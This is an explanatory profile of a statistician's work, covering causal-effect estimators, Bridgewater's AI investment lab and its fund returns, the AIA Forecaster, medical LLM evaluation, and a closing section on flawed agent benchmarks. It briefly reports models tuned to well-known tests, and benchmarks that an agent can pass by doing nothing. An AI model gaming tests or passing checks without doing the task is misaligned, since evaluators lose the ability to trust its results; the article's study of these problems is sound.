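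With so much data, all three metalearners gave almost the same answers, so these findings are not evidence for the X-learner in particular. The X-learner had the lowest error, however, when Künzel and colleagues drew smaller samples from simulated data based on the experiment.

In the second application, the choice of metalearner made a large difference. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla had found that ten-minute doorstep conversations in Miami reduced prejudice against transgender people. The average improvement was 0.22 on a scale from about −2.3 to 2, with a standard error of 0.07, and they found no evidence that the effect varied with people's characteristics. The final sample had only 501 people. The S-learner estimated almost no effect for nearly everyone, which contradicts the clear average effect. The T-learner's estimates were widely spread. The X-learner's estimates were less spread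 out, and Künzel and colleagues saw "strong evidence" that only some people had responded.

That conclusion needs caution, because none of the metalearners' 95% intervals contained the true effect 95% of the time in simulations based on the Michigan data. For more than 11% of voters, the X-learner's estimates were off by over 15 percentage points on average across repeated samples, nearly twice the letter's average effect. The simulation treated the T-learner's estimates as the true effects, which may have made them more irregular than real effects. But when Künzel and colleagues left everyone aged 30 to 40 untreated, so that the data contained no information about the effect on that group, the intervals for it became narrower and missed the true effect more often.

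Künzel and colleagues reported these failures and urged great caution with data that did not come from experiments. They advised researchers to use one part of their data to find promising subgroups and another part to check them. The Miami result came from 501 people, so it is best treated as a hypothesis to test in another experiment.

### The R-learner and the DR-learner

Two popular rivals give the propensity score a larger role. Acharki, Lugo and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of meta-learners for estimating multi-valued treatment heterogeneous effects*, describe both. The R-learner, by Xinkun Nie and Stefan Wager, predicts each person's outcome, m̂(X), without knowing whether they were treated, and estimates their propensity score, ê(X). With T equal to 1 for treated people and 0 for others, it then chooses the function τ that makes this sum as small as possible:

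Σ {[Yᵢ − m̂(Xᵢ)] − [Tᵢ − ê(Xᵢ)] τ(Xᵢ)}²

If treated people of a certain kind did better than predicted and similar untreated people did worse, a positive τ for that group reduces the sum.

The DR-learner, by Edward Kennedy, begins with the T-learner's estimate and corrects it using the errors of the outcome models. It calculates the following for each person, then trains a model to predict it from the covariates:

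μ̂₁(X) − μ̂₀(X) + T[Y − μ̂₁(X)]/ê(X) − (1 − T)[Y − μ̂₀(X)]/[1 − ê(X)]

DR stands for "doubly robust", meaning the method can give the right answer if either the outcome models or the propensity scores are correct. In a randomised trial the propensity scores are known, so bad outcome models add noise but not bias.

The noise can be severe when few people are treated. In the email example, the fitted line was $7.20 too high for the one emailed customer with two past orders, and dividing that error by the propensity score of 0.001 gives a correction of −$7,200. Averaged over the 1,000 customers with two past orders, the correction lowers the T-learner's estimate from $11.20 to $4, which is close to the truth. But if two such customers had been emailed by chance instead of one, with the same fitted line, the estimate would have been −$3.20. The X-learner avoids these huge corrections but depends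 more on the model of untreated outcomes.

Later comparisons have not found one method that is best overall. Acharki and colleagues found that the R-learner fails when a treatment has several levels, such as different doses, because many different answers then fit equally well. This finding does not apply to yes-or-no treatments. They also cite a proof that the DR-learner and a revised X-learner can both, under some conditions, learn as fast as if every person's treatment effect were visible.

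In *Comparison of methods that combine multiple randomized trials to estimate heterogeneous treatment* (2023), Brantner, Zhao and colleagues compared the S-learner, the X-learner and causal forests, which use trees designed to separate people with different treatment effects. They tested the methods on simulated data from several trials, then on data from four real trials of treatments for major depression. In the simulations, the best method depended on the shape of the treatment effect, as Künzel and colleagues had found. Allowing the effect to differ between trials improved the results.

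Both comparisons print the X-learner's weights in reverse. The model trained on treated people gets more weight when treatment is common, but it should get more when treatment is rare. In the email example, the reversed weights would produce almost the same erratic figures as the T-learner. The mistake makes no difference when half of the people are treated, but it would disadvantage the X-learner in the unbalanced experiments it was designed for.

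### Facebook and panel data

Sekhon also wrote two papers with co-authors who included researchers at Facebook. "Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments", written with Drew Dimmery and Eytan Bakshy and published in 2019, deals with experiments that test many versions of something at once. The best-looking result in such an experiment is probably partly due to luck. Shrinkage corrects for this by pulling every estimate towards the average, and it moves the noisiest estimates furthest. The other paper, published in 2020 with Chelsea Zhang, Sean Taylor and Curtiss Cobb, is about choosing which survey questions to ask each person. Jon McAuliffe, a co-author of the paper on confidence sequences, also worked at the Voleon Group, an investment firm, and by then Sekhon was at Bridgewater.

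Sekhon published "Same Root Different Leaves" with Dennis Shen, Peng Ding and Bin Yu in *Econometrica* in 2023. It concerns panel data, which follow the same units, such as states, over time. Researchers can use these data to estimate a policy's effect by predicting what would have happened without the policy. They can base the prediction on patterns over time or on other units in the same period. The paper proves that the two approaches often give identical estimates but different measures of uncertainty.

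## Building AI for investment at Bridgewater, 2018 to 2026

Sekhon's work on blocking and confidence sequences suits researchers who can run experiments and collect plenty of data. Bridgewater Associates, where he worked from 2018, could not run experiments such as assigning interest rates to countries at random, or collect much data on rare events such as recessions.

### Why economic history is a small sample

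Ray Dalio started Bridgewater in a two-bedroom New York apartment in 1975. Sen (2026) reported in *Bridgewater's flagship macro fund gains 8.1% in first half amid market volatility* that the firm managed about $102 billion by mid-2026. Its flagship, Pure Alpha, is a macro fund, which trades on economy-wide forces such as growth, inflation and interest rates.

For decades Bridgewater relied on an expert system. Its staff wrote down rules about how economies drive prices, tested them on long historical records and programmed computers to apply them. Around the time Greg Jensen, now co-chief investment officer, joined in the 1990s, people still applied the rules themselves, with egg timers. In a podcast interview published in 2023 as *Co-CIO Greg Jensen on AI, Our Outlook, and Optimistic Pricing*, Jensen explained why rivals who let programs find the rules in the data had mostly failed.

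One reason is that there are too few independent observations. Economic cycles last about seven years and debt cycles can last 70, so 150 years of records contain about 21 economic cycles and two debt cycles. Daily prices add many rows but much less information, because thousands of days in the same boom share the same cause.

The signals are also weak. If a rule correctly predicted whether bonds would rise or fall over the next quarter 55% of the time, it would take 400 quarters, or a century, for its record to stand two standard errors above coin-flipping. A program that tried 1,000 useless rules on the same century of data would find about 25 that did at least as well by luck, a problem statisticians call overfitting.

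Markets also change as people learn. Jensen's example was Zillow, a property company that used AI to find and buy houses it thought were underpriced. It had a huge number of prices, but they came from a short period and covered little of the housing cycle. And when Zillow won an auction, the other bidders often knew something about the house that Zillow didn't, so the houses it bought were worse than others with the same recorded characteristics. This is the same selection problem as in the hospital example.

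### The AI unit under David Ferrucci

Bridgewater's AI work began before Sekhon arrived. At the end of 2012 the firm hired David Ferrucci, who had led the IBM team that built Watson, the computer that beat human players on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The Global Treasurer's *Bridgewater Associates to focus on machine learning* (2015) reported plans for a six-person unit under Ferrucci that would write algorithms to make predictions from historical data and probabilities.

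Jensen said that Watson had worked purely from data, without the ability to reason, and that Ferrucci wanted to add a "reasoning engine". Ferrucci later pursued the same idea at his own company, Elemental Cognition, in partnership with Bridgewater. The Connecticut Academy of Science and Engineering lists him as both that company's founder and Bridgewater's director of artificial intelligence. He worked with Bridgewater until 2021, according to the firm's summary of its AI work, so he and Sekhon overlapped for about three years. The plan to combine statistics with machine reasoning therefore predated Sekhon's arrival.

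### From head of machine learning to chief scientist

Bridgewater has published little about what Sekhon did as head of machine learning, his first post there. Jensen mentioned that the firm had first used some of these techniques to monitor its transaction costs, where short-term data are plentiful, but did not say who did the work.

In 2023 Sekhon became head of AI and machine learning and chief scientist of a new unit, AIA Labs. Basak (2024), in *Bridgewater starts $2 billion fund that uses machine learning for decision-making*, reported that the firm hired him as chief scientist in 2018, but he probably didn't get that title until 2023.

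AIA stands for Artificial Investment Associate, after the investment associates who work as analysts at the firm. The lab aims to build an "artificial investor" that matches or beats human experts at everything investors do. The lab had 17 people in June 2023, including Jensen. He said the other 16 worked on it full time, although Sekhon, presumably one of them, also held his Yale chair. Bridgewater paid for such long-term projects by retaining far more of its earnings than before.

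Jensen thought the time was right because of large language models (LLMs), AI models that are trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions and carry out tasks. On Bridgewater's internal tests, GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, scored about as well as a first-year investment associate, and GPT-4 did significantly better. But that November, Bridgewater (2023) reported that most complex work still needed "a fair amount of human intermediation".

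### How the system makes and tests theories

Bridgewater's system combines LLMs, reasoning tools and statistical models of tabular data (figures in rows and columns, such as each country's monthly inflation). The firm calls its tabular models "de-optimized" but has not publicly defined the term. It probably means that Bridgewater deliberately fits the models less closely to past data, which would limit overfitting.

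Jensen called it "hopeless" to have an LLM pick stocks alone. Developers train LLMs to continue text plausibly, so they sometimes produce false statements, known as hallucinations. Statistical models are precise about the past but poor at predicting a future that differs from it. The lab uses them together:

1. An LLM proposes theories about what moves prices.
2. Statistical models test whether each theory held in the past, identify its flaws and suggest changes.
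3. An LLM explains the statistical results in words and raises competing theories.
4. People or other AI programs question the explanation, which leads to more tests.

To find out why a model reached a conclusion, the researchers add or remove information and see how the conclusion changes. Jensen compared this to questioning traders who can't fully explain their own instincts.

A made-up example shows why the statistical models need a theory. Suppose they find that economies grow faster when interest rates are high. Central banks often raise rates because the economy is already strong, just as the doctor gave the drug mostly to the sickest patients, so the finding doesn't show that raising rates speeds up growth. An LLM trained on economics writing could suggest this explanation. The statistical models could then compare periods that began with equally strong economies.

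Bridgewater tried the system on real questions of this kind. Basak reported that one question was how asset prices would respond if Donald Trump won the 2024 election and raised tariffs on Chinese goods. Another was how bond prices respond when the Federal Reserve shrinks its bond holdings.

Bridgewater describes causal reasoning as the foundation of AIA Labs on the lab's web page. It argues that ordinary statistical learning works when past and future cases are interchangeable, which is rarely true of markets. This focus fits Sekhon's expertise well, but the firm has not said whether the fund uses any of his published methods.

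The second step is also a weaker check than it seems, because an LLM's training text includes descriptions of past crashes and recoveries. Its theories may fit those events only because people wrote about them afterwards. Only events after the training data ends can test such theories properly, and those take time to accumulate.

### Outside models and human decisions

When the fund opened to clients in 2024, it relied on technology Bridgewater had spent more than a decade building. The firm planned to add models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity. Jensen had personally invested in OpenAI's first funding round and been one of Anthropic's first investors.

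Jensen's public remarks about whether LLMs understand greed are not entirely consistent. In 2023 he said that they "pretty much understand the concept of greed", unlike statistical models. But a year later Basak quoted him as saying "they don't know what greed is", apparently about LLMs. He may have meant statistical models, since the remark closely matches his earlier criticism of them.

People still manage risk, acquire data and execute trades, at least in part. According to Institutional Investor (2026), people train the machine that determines the AI fund's trading rules, while in Bridgewater's other funds AI helps people turn their own intuition into rules. In its risk disclosure, Bridgewater also allows itself to use AI tools directly for investment decisions and warns that their outputs will contain errors, some potentially serious.

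Later publications describe some of the lab's work in more detail. In June 2026, three months after Sekhon's move to DeepMind, the lab's researchers reported that even the simplest parts of an investor's job were surprisingly difficult for LLMs. They had trained a model that filtered information better than the leading general-purpose models, at a fraction of the cost. In August they described another model that turns ordinary questions into database queries.

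Bridgewater has not disclosed what the fund holds, how much LLMs influence its trades or how often people overrule the system. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether its profits come from causal reasoning or from something simpler, such as following price trends.

### The fund's size and returns

Bridgewater began a pilot in late 2023 with about $100 million of Pure Alpha's money. A separate fund, now called AIA Macro, started trading on 1 July 2024 with almost $2 billion from more than half a dozen clients, according to Basak. Bridgewater says it had raised $1.6 billion by that date.

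By the end of 2025 the fund had raised more than $5 billion, according to *Bridgewater, D.E. Shaw among top hedge fund gainers of 2025* (Kumar, 2026). In July 2026 Sen put its assets at about $4.5 billion. Some clients may have withdrawn money, or the two figures may measure different things.

Bridgewater does not publish the fund's returns, so the figures below come from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. The 11.9% often given for 2025 comes from a Reuters report (Sen, 2025) that relied on one source and covered the year only to 29 December. Kumar and Institutional Investor both gave 11% for the full year, which is the better figure. The latest returns are from Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater's Pure Alpha up 18.4% YTD as macro strategy rebounds* (2026), which cites Reuters.

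| Period | AIA fund | Pure Alpha | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, to 29 September | 6.5% | 26.2% | Institutional Investor |
| 2025, to 29 December | 11.9% | 33% | Sen |
| 2025, full year | 11% | 34% | Kumar |
| 2026, first half | 8.1% | 8.1% | Sen |
| 2026, to late September | 16.4% | 18.4% | Hedgeweek |

The AI fund's 2025 result was unremarkable. Over the full year, 25 of the 33 funds in Kumar's table did better than the AI fund, and Pure Alpha returned three times as much. The average macro hedge fund had gained about 15% by the end of November.

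### Why one year settles little

A fund's volatility is the standard deviation of its yearly returns. The version of Pure Alpha that gained 34% has a volatility target of 18%. Institutional Investor called the AI fund "AIA Labs 15", which suggests a target of 15%. If both funds had the same expected return and moved independently, the difference between their yearly returns would have a standard deviation of √(18² + 15²), or about 23 percentage points.

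The actual difference in 2025 was 23 points. Luck alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one year in three. If the funds tended to move together, with a correlation of 0.5, it would still happen about one year in six.

Most of the AI fund's gain that year also came in a few months. It had made less than 1% by the end of June, then made 5.6% in the third quarter. Pure Alpha's history is another reason for caution. It returned less than 3% a year between 2012 and 2024, so even with the record gain of 2025, its average from 2012 to 2025 is at most about 5% a year.

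Pure Alpha is still ahead over a longer period, though not decisively. According to Hedgeweek, the AI fund returned 13.2% a year from its launch in late 2023 to September 2026. Pure Alpha's reported returns imply 22% to 23% a year since the start of 2024. Assuming independent returns and the same volatilities, the standard error of that difference is about 14 percentage points. If the true gap were 10 points a year, it would take about 22 years of results for the gap to be two standard errors from zero.

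The same uncertainty applies to the AI fund's success. At 15% volatility, a 95% interval around its annual return would run from about −4% to 31%. The record also includes the pilot, when the strategy managed only about $100 million.

In a LinkedIn post quoted by CRN, Sekhon wrote that markets had attracted him as "the ultimate game", because nobody can solve them and AI systems can't max out their benchmarks. Bridgewater adds that an AI model can't memorise the answers. Both points are reasonable, but markets are also such a noisy benchmark that it may take decades to tell which of two funds is better, while a mathematics test can rank two AI models in an afternoon.

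The AI fund could still be useful to clients even with lower returns. Jensen said in 2023 that the lab's conclusions were very different from the rest of the firm's. If the fund's losses came at different times from Pure Alpha's, holding both funds would be less risky than holding either one alone. Bridgewater has not published how closely the two funds' returns move together.

### Sekhon's share of the work

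Sekhon also said in the post CRN quoted that he had "co-founded AIA Labs at Bridgewater alongside co-CIO Greg Jensen". Jensen wrote in Bridgewater's *Is an AI Bubble Ahead of Us or Behind Us?* (2024), "I founded AIA Labs at Bridgewater at the beginning of 2023". Both accounts could be true if Jensen set up the unit and Sekhon led its science from the start.

Other sources support that division. Sen's report at the end of 2025 named both men as leaders of the team, but InvestmentNews' *Bridgewater soars 26% to lead pack of biggest hedge funds* reported that Jensen ran the fund. Jensen was also responsible for Pure Alpha. In March 2026, Sen credited Sekhon with "a key role" in building the lab but added that Sekhon had held no investing responsibilities.

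The returns are therefore not Sekhon's record as an investor, but they may still reflect his work, because a machine sets the fund's trading rules and he was chief scientist of the group that built it. It is impossible to say how much they reflect it, because the lab also used Bridgewater's long-run economic database, built over decades, and its public descriptions don't credit particular models to particular people. The fund gained almost 8% in the third quarter of 2026, after he had left the lab.

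His contribution is easier to see in the lab's published research, including the AIA Forecaster, a system that estimates the probability of future events.

### Explaining AI to investors

Sekhon also helped Bridgewater explain AI to its clients and the public. In September 2024, Jensen wrote that he and Sekhon both expected many of the limitations of LLMs to disappear within about three years. The main limitations Jensen described were hallucination and difficulty planning more than a few steps ahead.

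On 16 October 2024 Bridgewater released a video presentation in which Sekhon set out a framework for judging where AI was and where it was going. Bridgewater's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page listing the firm's work on the subject, describes the framework as a way to resolve "a key paradox" in the field but does not name it. The paradox may be the one the lab described in 2023, that models passed difficult professional exams but struggled to do the jobs those exams were for.

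Sekhon's best-known piece for investors is about DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab that released R1 in January 2025. R1, a model that reasons through several steps before answering, matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and reasoning tests at about a twentieth of the cost in practical use. Investors worried that companies would need fewer expensive chips. On 27 January Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost 17% of its value, or $593 billion, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Mandl and Barbuscia (2025) reported that Bridgewater sent out a note by Jensen and Sekhon the same day.

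The public version, *What China's DeepSeek Means for AI*, explained that DeepSeek's widely misunderstood figure of $6 million covered only the final training run. Salaries, data and all the earlier experiments brought the total to at least $100 million. Jensen and Sekhon also thought the improvement was roughly on trend. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, had cost about a tenth as much per call as the original GPT-4, which was 15 months older and less capable, so the price had fallen roughly sixfold per year.

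Jensen and Sekhon based their advice to investors on who gains when AI models become cheap. They expected leading labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic to find it harder to profit from their existing models, because competitors could soon offer something nearly as good. Companies that build products on those models and the big cloud providers would benefit. They expected some technology shares to fall in the short term but thought demand for computing power would probably grow faster.

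That last prediction depends on how strongly people respond to lower prices. If the cost of an answer falls to a twentieth, total spending rises only if people ask for more than 20 times as many answers. Jensen and Sekhon argued that demand was far from its limit but gave no estimate.

Later spending supports them. In September 2024, analysts expected the largest American technology companies other than Nvidia to invest a little over $250 billion a year by 2026. By March 2026, Bridgewater was projecting about $650 billion for that year, for a slightly different group of companies. The increase contradicts the fear that cheaper models would make spending collapse, though it doesn't prove that cheaper models caused spending to rise.

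Some of their other claims were less certain. They wrote that R1 was probably tuned to well-known tests, because early evidence suggested its scores fell more than competing models' scores when researchers changed the questions slightly. They also suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on o1's output and had access to Nvidia chips covered by US export controls. They acknowledged that the evidence about o1 was inconclusive, and for the chips they mostly cited what others believed. The note disclosed that Jensen had a personal investment in Anthropic, one of the labs whose prospects it discussed.

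In November 2025, Jensen and Sekhon published another short note, about Gemini 3, a new model from Google. Sekhon joined Google four months later.

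## Research on language models, 2023 to 2025

From 2023, Sekhon co-wrote papers about large language models with colleagues at Yale and at AIA Labs, the Bridgewater unit where he was chief scientist. The papers cover forecasting, medical advice, tests of AI agents and political persuasion. He is not the first author of any paper described below, and all but one have at least 14 authors, so the results are the work of teams.

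### How to score a probability

The work closest to Bridgewater's business is the AIA Forecaster, a system that reads the news and estimates the probability of future events. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system works and reports tests of it against people and markets. Sekhon is the last of the 14 authors. In many sciences the head of the group is listed last, which would fit his post, but the paper does not describe each author's contribution.

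Judgmental forecasting means weighing evidence that a statistical model has no input for and turning it into a probability. For example, a model that predicts a building's price from the prices of similar buildings cannot use a news story that the building next door has begun to tilt, although anyone who read the story would expect the price to fall. The system answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether people would widely blame an AI cyberattack for a billion-dollar infrastructure disaster in a G20 country before 2025.

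Good forecasts are calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. But calibration is not enough. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

The Brier score measures both calibration and the ability to tell one case from another. For a single forecast it is (p − o)², where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's score is the average over many questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while 50% always scores 0.25. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning scores 0.49 on wet days and 0.09 on dry ones, an average of 0.21. Saying 0% every day would average 0.30. To get below 0.21, the forecaster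 has to know something about which days will be wet.

### Ten searches of the news

For each question, the system starts ten separate runs of an LLM, normally OpenAI's o3. Each run, or agent, chooses its own searches, uses the results to choose the next ones, and then gives a probability with its reasoning. Earlier systems mostly had the LLM write a few queries at the start and then gave it the results.

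Search matters because an LLM's training data doesn't cover later events. On 27 June 2025, Elon Musk announced that the AI model Grok 4 would come out just after 4 July. On a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, the implied chance of a release that year jumped to between 95% and 99%. A model trained a year earlier could not have had the announcement in its training data.

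Previous studies had nevertheless found that search did not improve LLM forecasts. Alur and colleagues found two likely reasons. One was poor searching. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting test, their system scored 0.1230 without search, 0.1217 with a fixed search procedure and the weaker of two search services, and 0.1140 with the better service and agents that chose their own searches (lower is better). The other was that researchers had often included the prediction-market price in the question. The price already reflects much of the news, so it can make up for poor searching.

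### A supervisor for ten opinions

The ten agents often disagree. One may miss a key article, and another may start from a wrong estimate of how often similar events have happened. Averaging their forecasts removes much of this noise. If one forecast is 0% and another is 100%, their scores average 0.5 whatever happens, but their average forecast, 50%, scores 0.25 (lower is better). On ForecastBench, the average of ten forecasts scored 0.1140, compared with 0.1182 for one forecast chosen at random.

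Asking another LLM to judge the ten forecasts gave a worse result than averaging them. The score was 0.1191 when the LLM had to pick the best forecast and 0.1168 when it could write its own after reading all ten. The second method did worse than the average because the LLM tended to give outlying opinions too much weight.

The AIA Forecaster gives its supervisor, also an LLM, a narrower job:

1. List the points on which the ten agents disagree.
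2. Run new searches to settle those points, for instance by checking a fact or looking up a base rate.
3. Give an updated probability, and rate its confidence in the update as high, medium or low.

The system uses the update only if the rating is high, and otherwise keeps the average. This version scored 0.1125.

### Correcting for caution

LLMs also tend to give probabilities that are too close to 50%. Alur and colleagues thought this probably came from the stage of training that uses people's ratings of a model's answers. For example, they asked a model whether a swimming world record that had stood for 14 years would last another month. In its reasoning, the model lowered its answer from 98% to 97% to allow for unlikely events, such as a swimmer breaking the record in a time trial.

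The third part of the system, a correction called Platt scaling, moves every probability away from 50%. If p is the probability before correction, the corrected value is

p̂ = pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ]

Alur and colleagues set *a* to √3 (about 1.73), a value other researchers had proposed. They chose it in advance to avoid tuning the system to the test questions.

The formula raises the odds, p/(1 − p), to the power a. A forecast of 70% has odds of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. Raising 2.33 to the power 1.73 gives odds of 4.34, which correspond to a probability of 4.34/5.34, or 81%. Similarly, 30% becomes 19% and 95% becomes 99.4%, while 50% does not change.

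Moving a forecast from 70% to 81% improves the Brier score from 0.09 to 0.035 if the event happens, and worsens it from 0.49 to 0.66 if it doesn't. On average, the change helps only if events that the system rates at 70% happen more than about 76% of the time, the midpoint between the two forecasts. The correction therefore helps a forecaster that is too cautious and harms one that is well calibrated. It does the opposite of the shrinkage in Sekhon's paper with Facebook researchers, which pulls noisy estimates towards the average.

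The correction improved the full system's score to 0.1076, a bigger gain than the supervisor had produced. According to the report, the plain average of the ten forecasts also scored 0.1076 after correction, so the supervisor may add little when the correction is used.

### Level with the experts, behind the market

ForecastBench takes its questions from prediction markets and from data on subjects such as share prices, the weather and chess ratings. It also includes forecasts from members of the public and from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Alur and colleagues compared the system with the median forecast of each group. They used two ForecastBench question sets and a harder set of their own.

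| Forecaster | ForecastBench, 498 questions | ForecastBench, 602 questions | Prediction markets, 1,610 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 0.1451 | 0.1510 | – |
| Best earlier LLM system | 0.133 | 0.145 | – |
| o3 alone | 0.1221 | 0.1262 | 0.1324 |
| Superforecasters | 0.1110 | 0.1152 | – |
| AIA Forecaster | 0.1076 | 0.1099 | 0.1258 |
| Market price | – | – | 0.1106 |

The system scored slightly better than the superforecasters on both ForecastBench sets, but the differences could easily be due to chance (p-values of 0.15 and 0.09). People's forecasts can also be too cautious, so Alur and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the superforecasters' forecasts too. The system still scored better, even with the value of *a* that suited the superforecasters best.

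Market prices helped the system somewhat. On the 76 questions in the first set that came from prediction markets, it scored 0.085 without the price and 0.075 with it, and the headline result for those questions matches the score with the price. Because these questions make up only 15% of the set, removing the price would raise the overall score by about 0.0015, to roughly 0.109, still level with the superforecasters.

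The harder set covers politics, economics and technology. Alur and colleagues chose 322 actively traded markets that closed in April and May 2025 and asked about each one on five dates. The system did worse than the market price on this set. The reported p-value for the difference is 0.057, but the five versions of each question share one outcome, so the set contains less information than 1,610 separate questions would.

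Combining the two forecasts worked better than using either alone. The best combination gave the market price a weight of 0.67 and the system's forecast 0.33, so a market price of 60% and a system forecast of 90% would combine to about 70%. This combination scored 0.106, about 4% better than the market alone. This may be the most useful finding for an investor, because a fund can profit only from information that prices don't already reflect. However, the calculation leaves out trading costs, and prediction markets are much smaller than the bond and currency markets where Bridgewater trades.

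### Guarding against leaked answers

The events in all these questions had already happened by the time of the test, so a search could turn up the answers. Alur and colleagues used a model whose training data ended before the events. They also told the search services to return only pages from before each question's date, but this was not reliable. A search about the fashion company Tapestry with a July 2024 cut-off returned its July 2025 share price because the page had a live price display. Wikipedia articles caused a similar problem because the services returned the current versions.

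The team blocked some of the pages that caused repeated leaks and used another LLM to check the search results for information from after the cut-off. To test this checker, they read 502 results themselves and found 25 leaks. The checker had flagged 16 of these, along with 65 clean results. From these figures they estimated that about 1.65% of all results contained a leak.

They then measured how much the leaks could affect the ForecastBench score, leaving out the supervisor and the correction. Removing every flagged result changed the score from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Replacing the forecast with 50% for any question with five or more flags changed it to 0.1166. The problem was much worse with other models. OSS-120b, another OpenAI model, seemed to beat the market on the harder set with a score of 0.1076, but 17% of its searches had leaked information, affecting 57% of the questions.

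Because the checker missed more than a third of the leaks in the sample, the most convincing safeguard is a test on events that had not yet happened. In August 2025 the team ran the system for a week on open prediction markets, 64 of which had closed by 26 August. On those, the system scored 0.1002 and the market price 0.1111, a difference too small to mean much with so few questions. Without search the system scored 0.3609, worse than if it had answered 50% every time. This small test gives no sign that leaks produced the earlier results.

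### Where AI forecasting stands now

A year later, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), a paper from AIA Labs and MIT, described LLM systems as competitive with expert human forecasters. The paper addresses the logical inconsistencies that remain because these systems answer each question separately. For example, they may give a candidate a higher chance of winning by at least five points than of winning by at least one. Sekhon had left the lab by then and is not an author.

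Yuan and colleagues generated related questions for each original one, such as its opposite, and had an LLM forecast them all. They then trained a small model to read the forecasts together with the reasoning behind them and revise each one. On questions from May to July 2026, this improved the Brier score of a forecaster based on GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. It also reduced the inconsistencies by 82% to 90%. When they withheld the reasoning, the improvement in the Brier score was only 2.7%. (The questions differ from those of 2025, so the scores aren't comparable.)

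Platt scaling made the GPT-5.1 forecaster's score 1.7% worse. This suggests that only some LLMs are excessively cautious, so developers need to check again whether the correction helps whenever they change the model.

The AIA Forecaster also handles only simple yes-or-no questions. Alur and colleagues left conditional forecasts and numerical ones, such as the next inflation figure, for future work. Bridgewater's question about a Trump victory and higher tariffs was conditional.

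### GutGPT in a simulated emergency room

Sekhon's medical work with LLMs concerned bleeding in the digestive tract, the most common reason for admitting people to hospital with a digestive disorder. Doctors have to decide quickly who can safely go home. A group based mainly at Yale had built a machine-learning model that predicts whether a patient will need treatment such as a transfusion, or will die within 30 days. The group chose the version that correctly identified the most low-risk patients while still detecting 99% of those at risk.

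GutGPT is a chatbot, based on GPT-3.5, that reports this model's predictions and answers questions from clinical guidelines. Chan, You and colleagues (2023) tested it with doctors and medical students in *Assessing the Usability of GutGPT*. Participants worked in teams of two to four with a mannequin and a mock patient record. Sekhon is 14th of the paper's 15 authors.

The experiment had two phases. In the first, the researchers randomly gave each team a dashboard showing the predicted risk, either alone or with GutGPT. The teams decided whether to discharge or admit the patient in each of three cases, and the researchers surveyed their trust in such systems before and after. In the second phase, the researchers randomised the teams again, giving each the dashboard with either GutGPT or ordinary internet search. The teams managed two cases and took a knowledge test before and after.

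The published results are preliminary and cover 55 people. Trust rose in both groups. Participants who used GutGPT came to see such systems as easier to use, while the intention to use them rose more among those who had only the dashboard. Test scores generally improved with or without GutGPT, so the improvement doesn't show that the chatbot teaches better than a search engine.

Chan and colleagues ran no statistical tests because the sample was so small. They randomised teams rather than individuals, so the 55 people made up at most 27 units for comparison. The project later produced a longer paper, *Human-Algorithmic Interaction Using a Large Language Model-Augmented Artificial Intelligence Clinical Decision Support* (Rajashekar, Shin and colleagues, 2024), for a computing conference. Sekhon was tenth of its 16 authors.

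### Checking medical answers without a doctor

A hospital that wants to use an LLM has to choose among many models and settings, and having specialists grade thousands of answers is slow. *Expert of Experts Verification and Alignment (EVAL) Framework for Large Language Models* (Giuffrè, You and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to automate much of the grading. Sekhon is 17th of the 19 authors. Bradly Stadie, one of the two lead authors on the AIA Forecaster report, jointly supervised the work.

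The first part of EVAL ranks whole systems. Five senior authors of clinical guidelines wrote model answers to 13 questions about upper digestive bleeding. The researchers then put the questions to nine LLMs in 27 configurations. Some configurations used an unmodified model, while others supplied the guidelines with each question, trained the model further on them, or did both. A program measured how similar each configuration's answers were to the experts'.

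Agreement with the human graders' ranking depended heavily on the program. On the experts' questions, a simple comparison of the words used produced a ranking with a correlation of only 0.38, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The best program, which compares the meaning of words in context, reached 0.91. It also did well on 40 exam questions (0.86) and on 117 questions that trainee doctors had asked during simulations (0.81).

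Access to the guidelines improved most models. These are the percentages of correct answers for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model:

| Version of GPT-4o | Experts' questions | Exam questions | Trainees' questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 69.2% | 72.5% | 71.8% |
| Guidelines supplied with the question | 87.7% | 82.5% | 82.1% |
| Extra training on the guidelines | 88.5% | 87.5% | 84.6% |

The second part of EVAL checks individual answers. The researchers trained a reward model, a program that scores answers, on answers that doctors had already graded. The LLM writes five answers to a question and the system keeps the one with the highest score. For the GPT-4o version with extra training, this raised overall accuracy from 52.9% to 59.8%. (The paper's summary calls this an 8.36% improvement, but the two figures imply 13%.)

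Giuffrè and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how random an LLM's wording is, from 0 to 2. Most of the gain in accuracy came at temperatures of 1.2 or higher, which no hospital would choose. Below 1.2, the model was already right 89.3% of the time, and accuracy rose by only one percentage point. The reward model was also an imperfect filter at those lower temperatures. It missed a third of the wrong answers from one GPT-4 system. It caught 89% of the wrong answers from the GPT-4o version but also rejected 27% of the correct ones. The researchers acknowledged that the method might not work for other diseases, especially those with less standardised guidelines.

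### Tests that a program can pass by doing nothing

Automatic grading also causes problems outside medicine. Benchmarks for AI agents measure whether an agent has completed a task that takes several steps, such as fixing a program or changing a flight booking. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that many widely used benchmarks get this wrong. Sekhon is 18th of the 25 authors, who come from universities, companies and the British government's AI safety institute.

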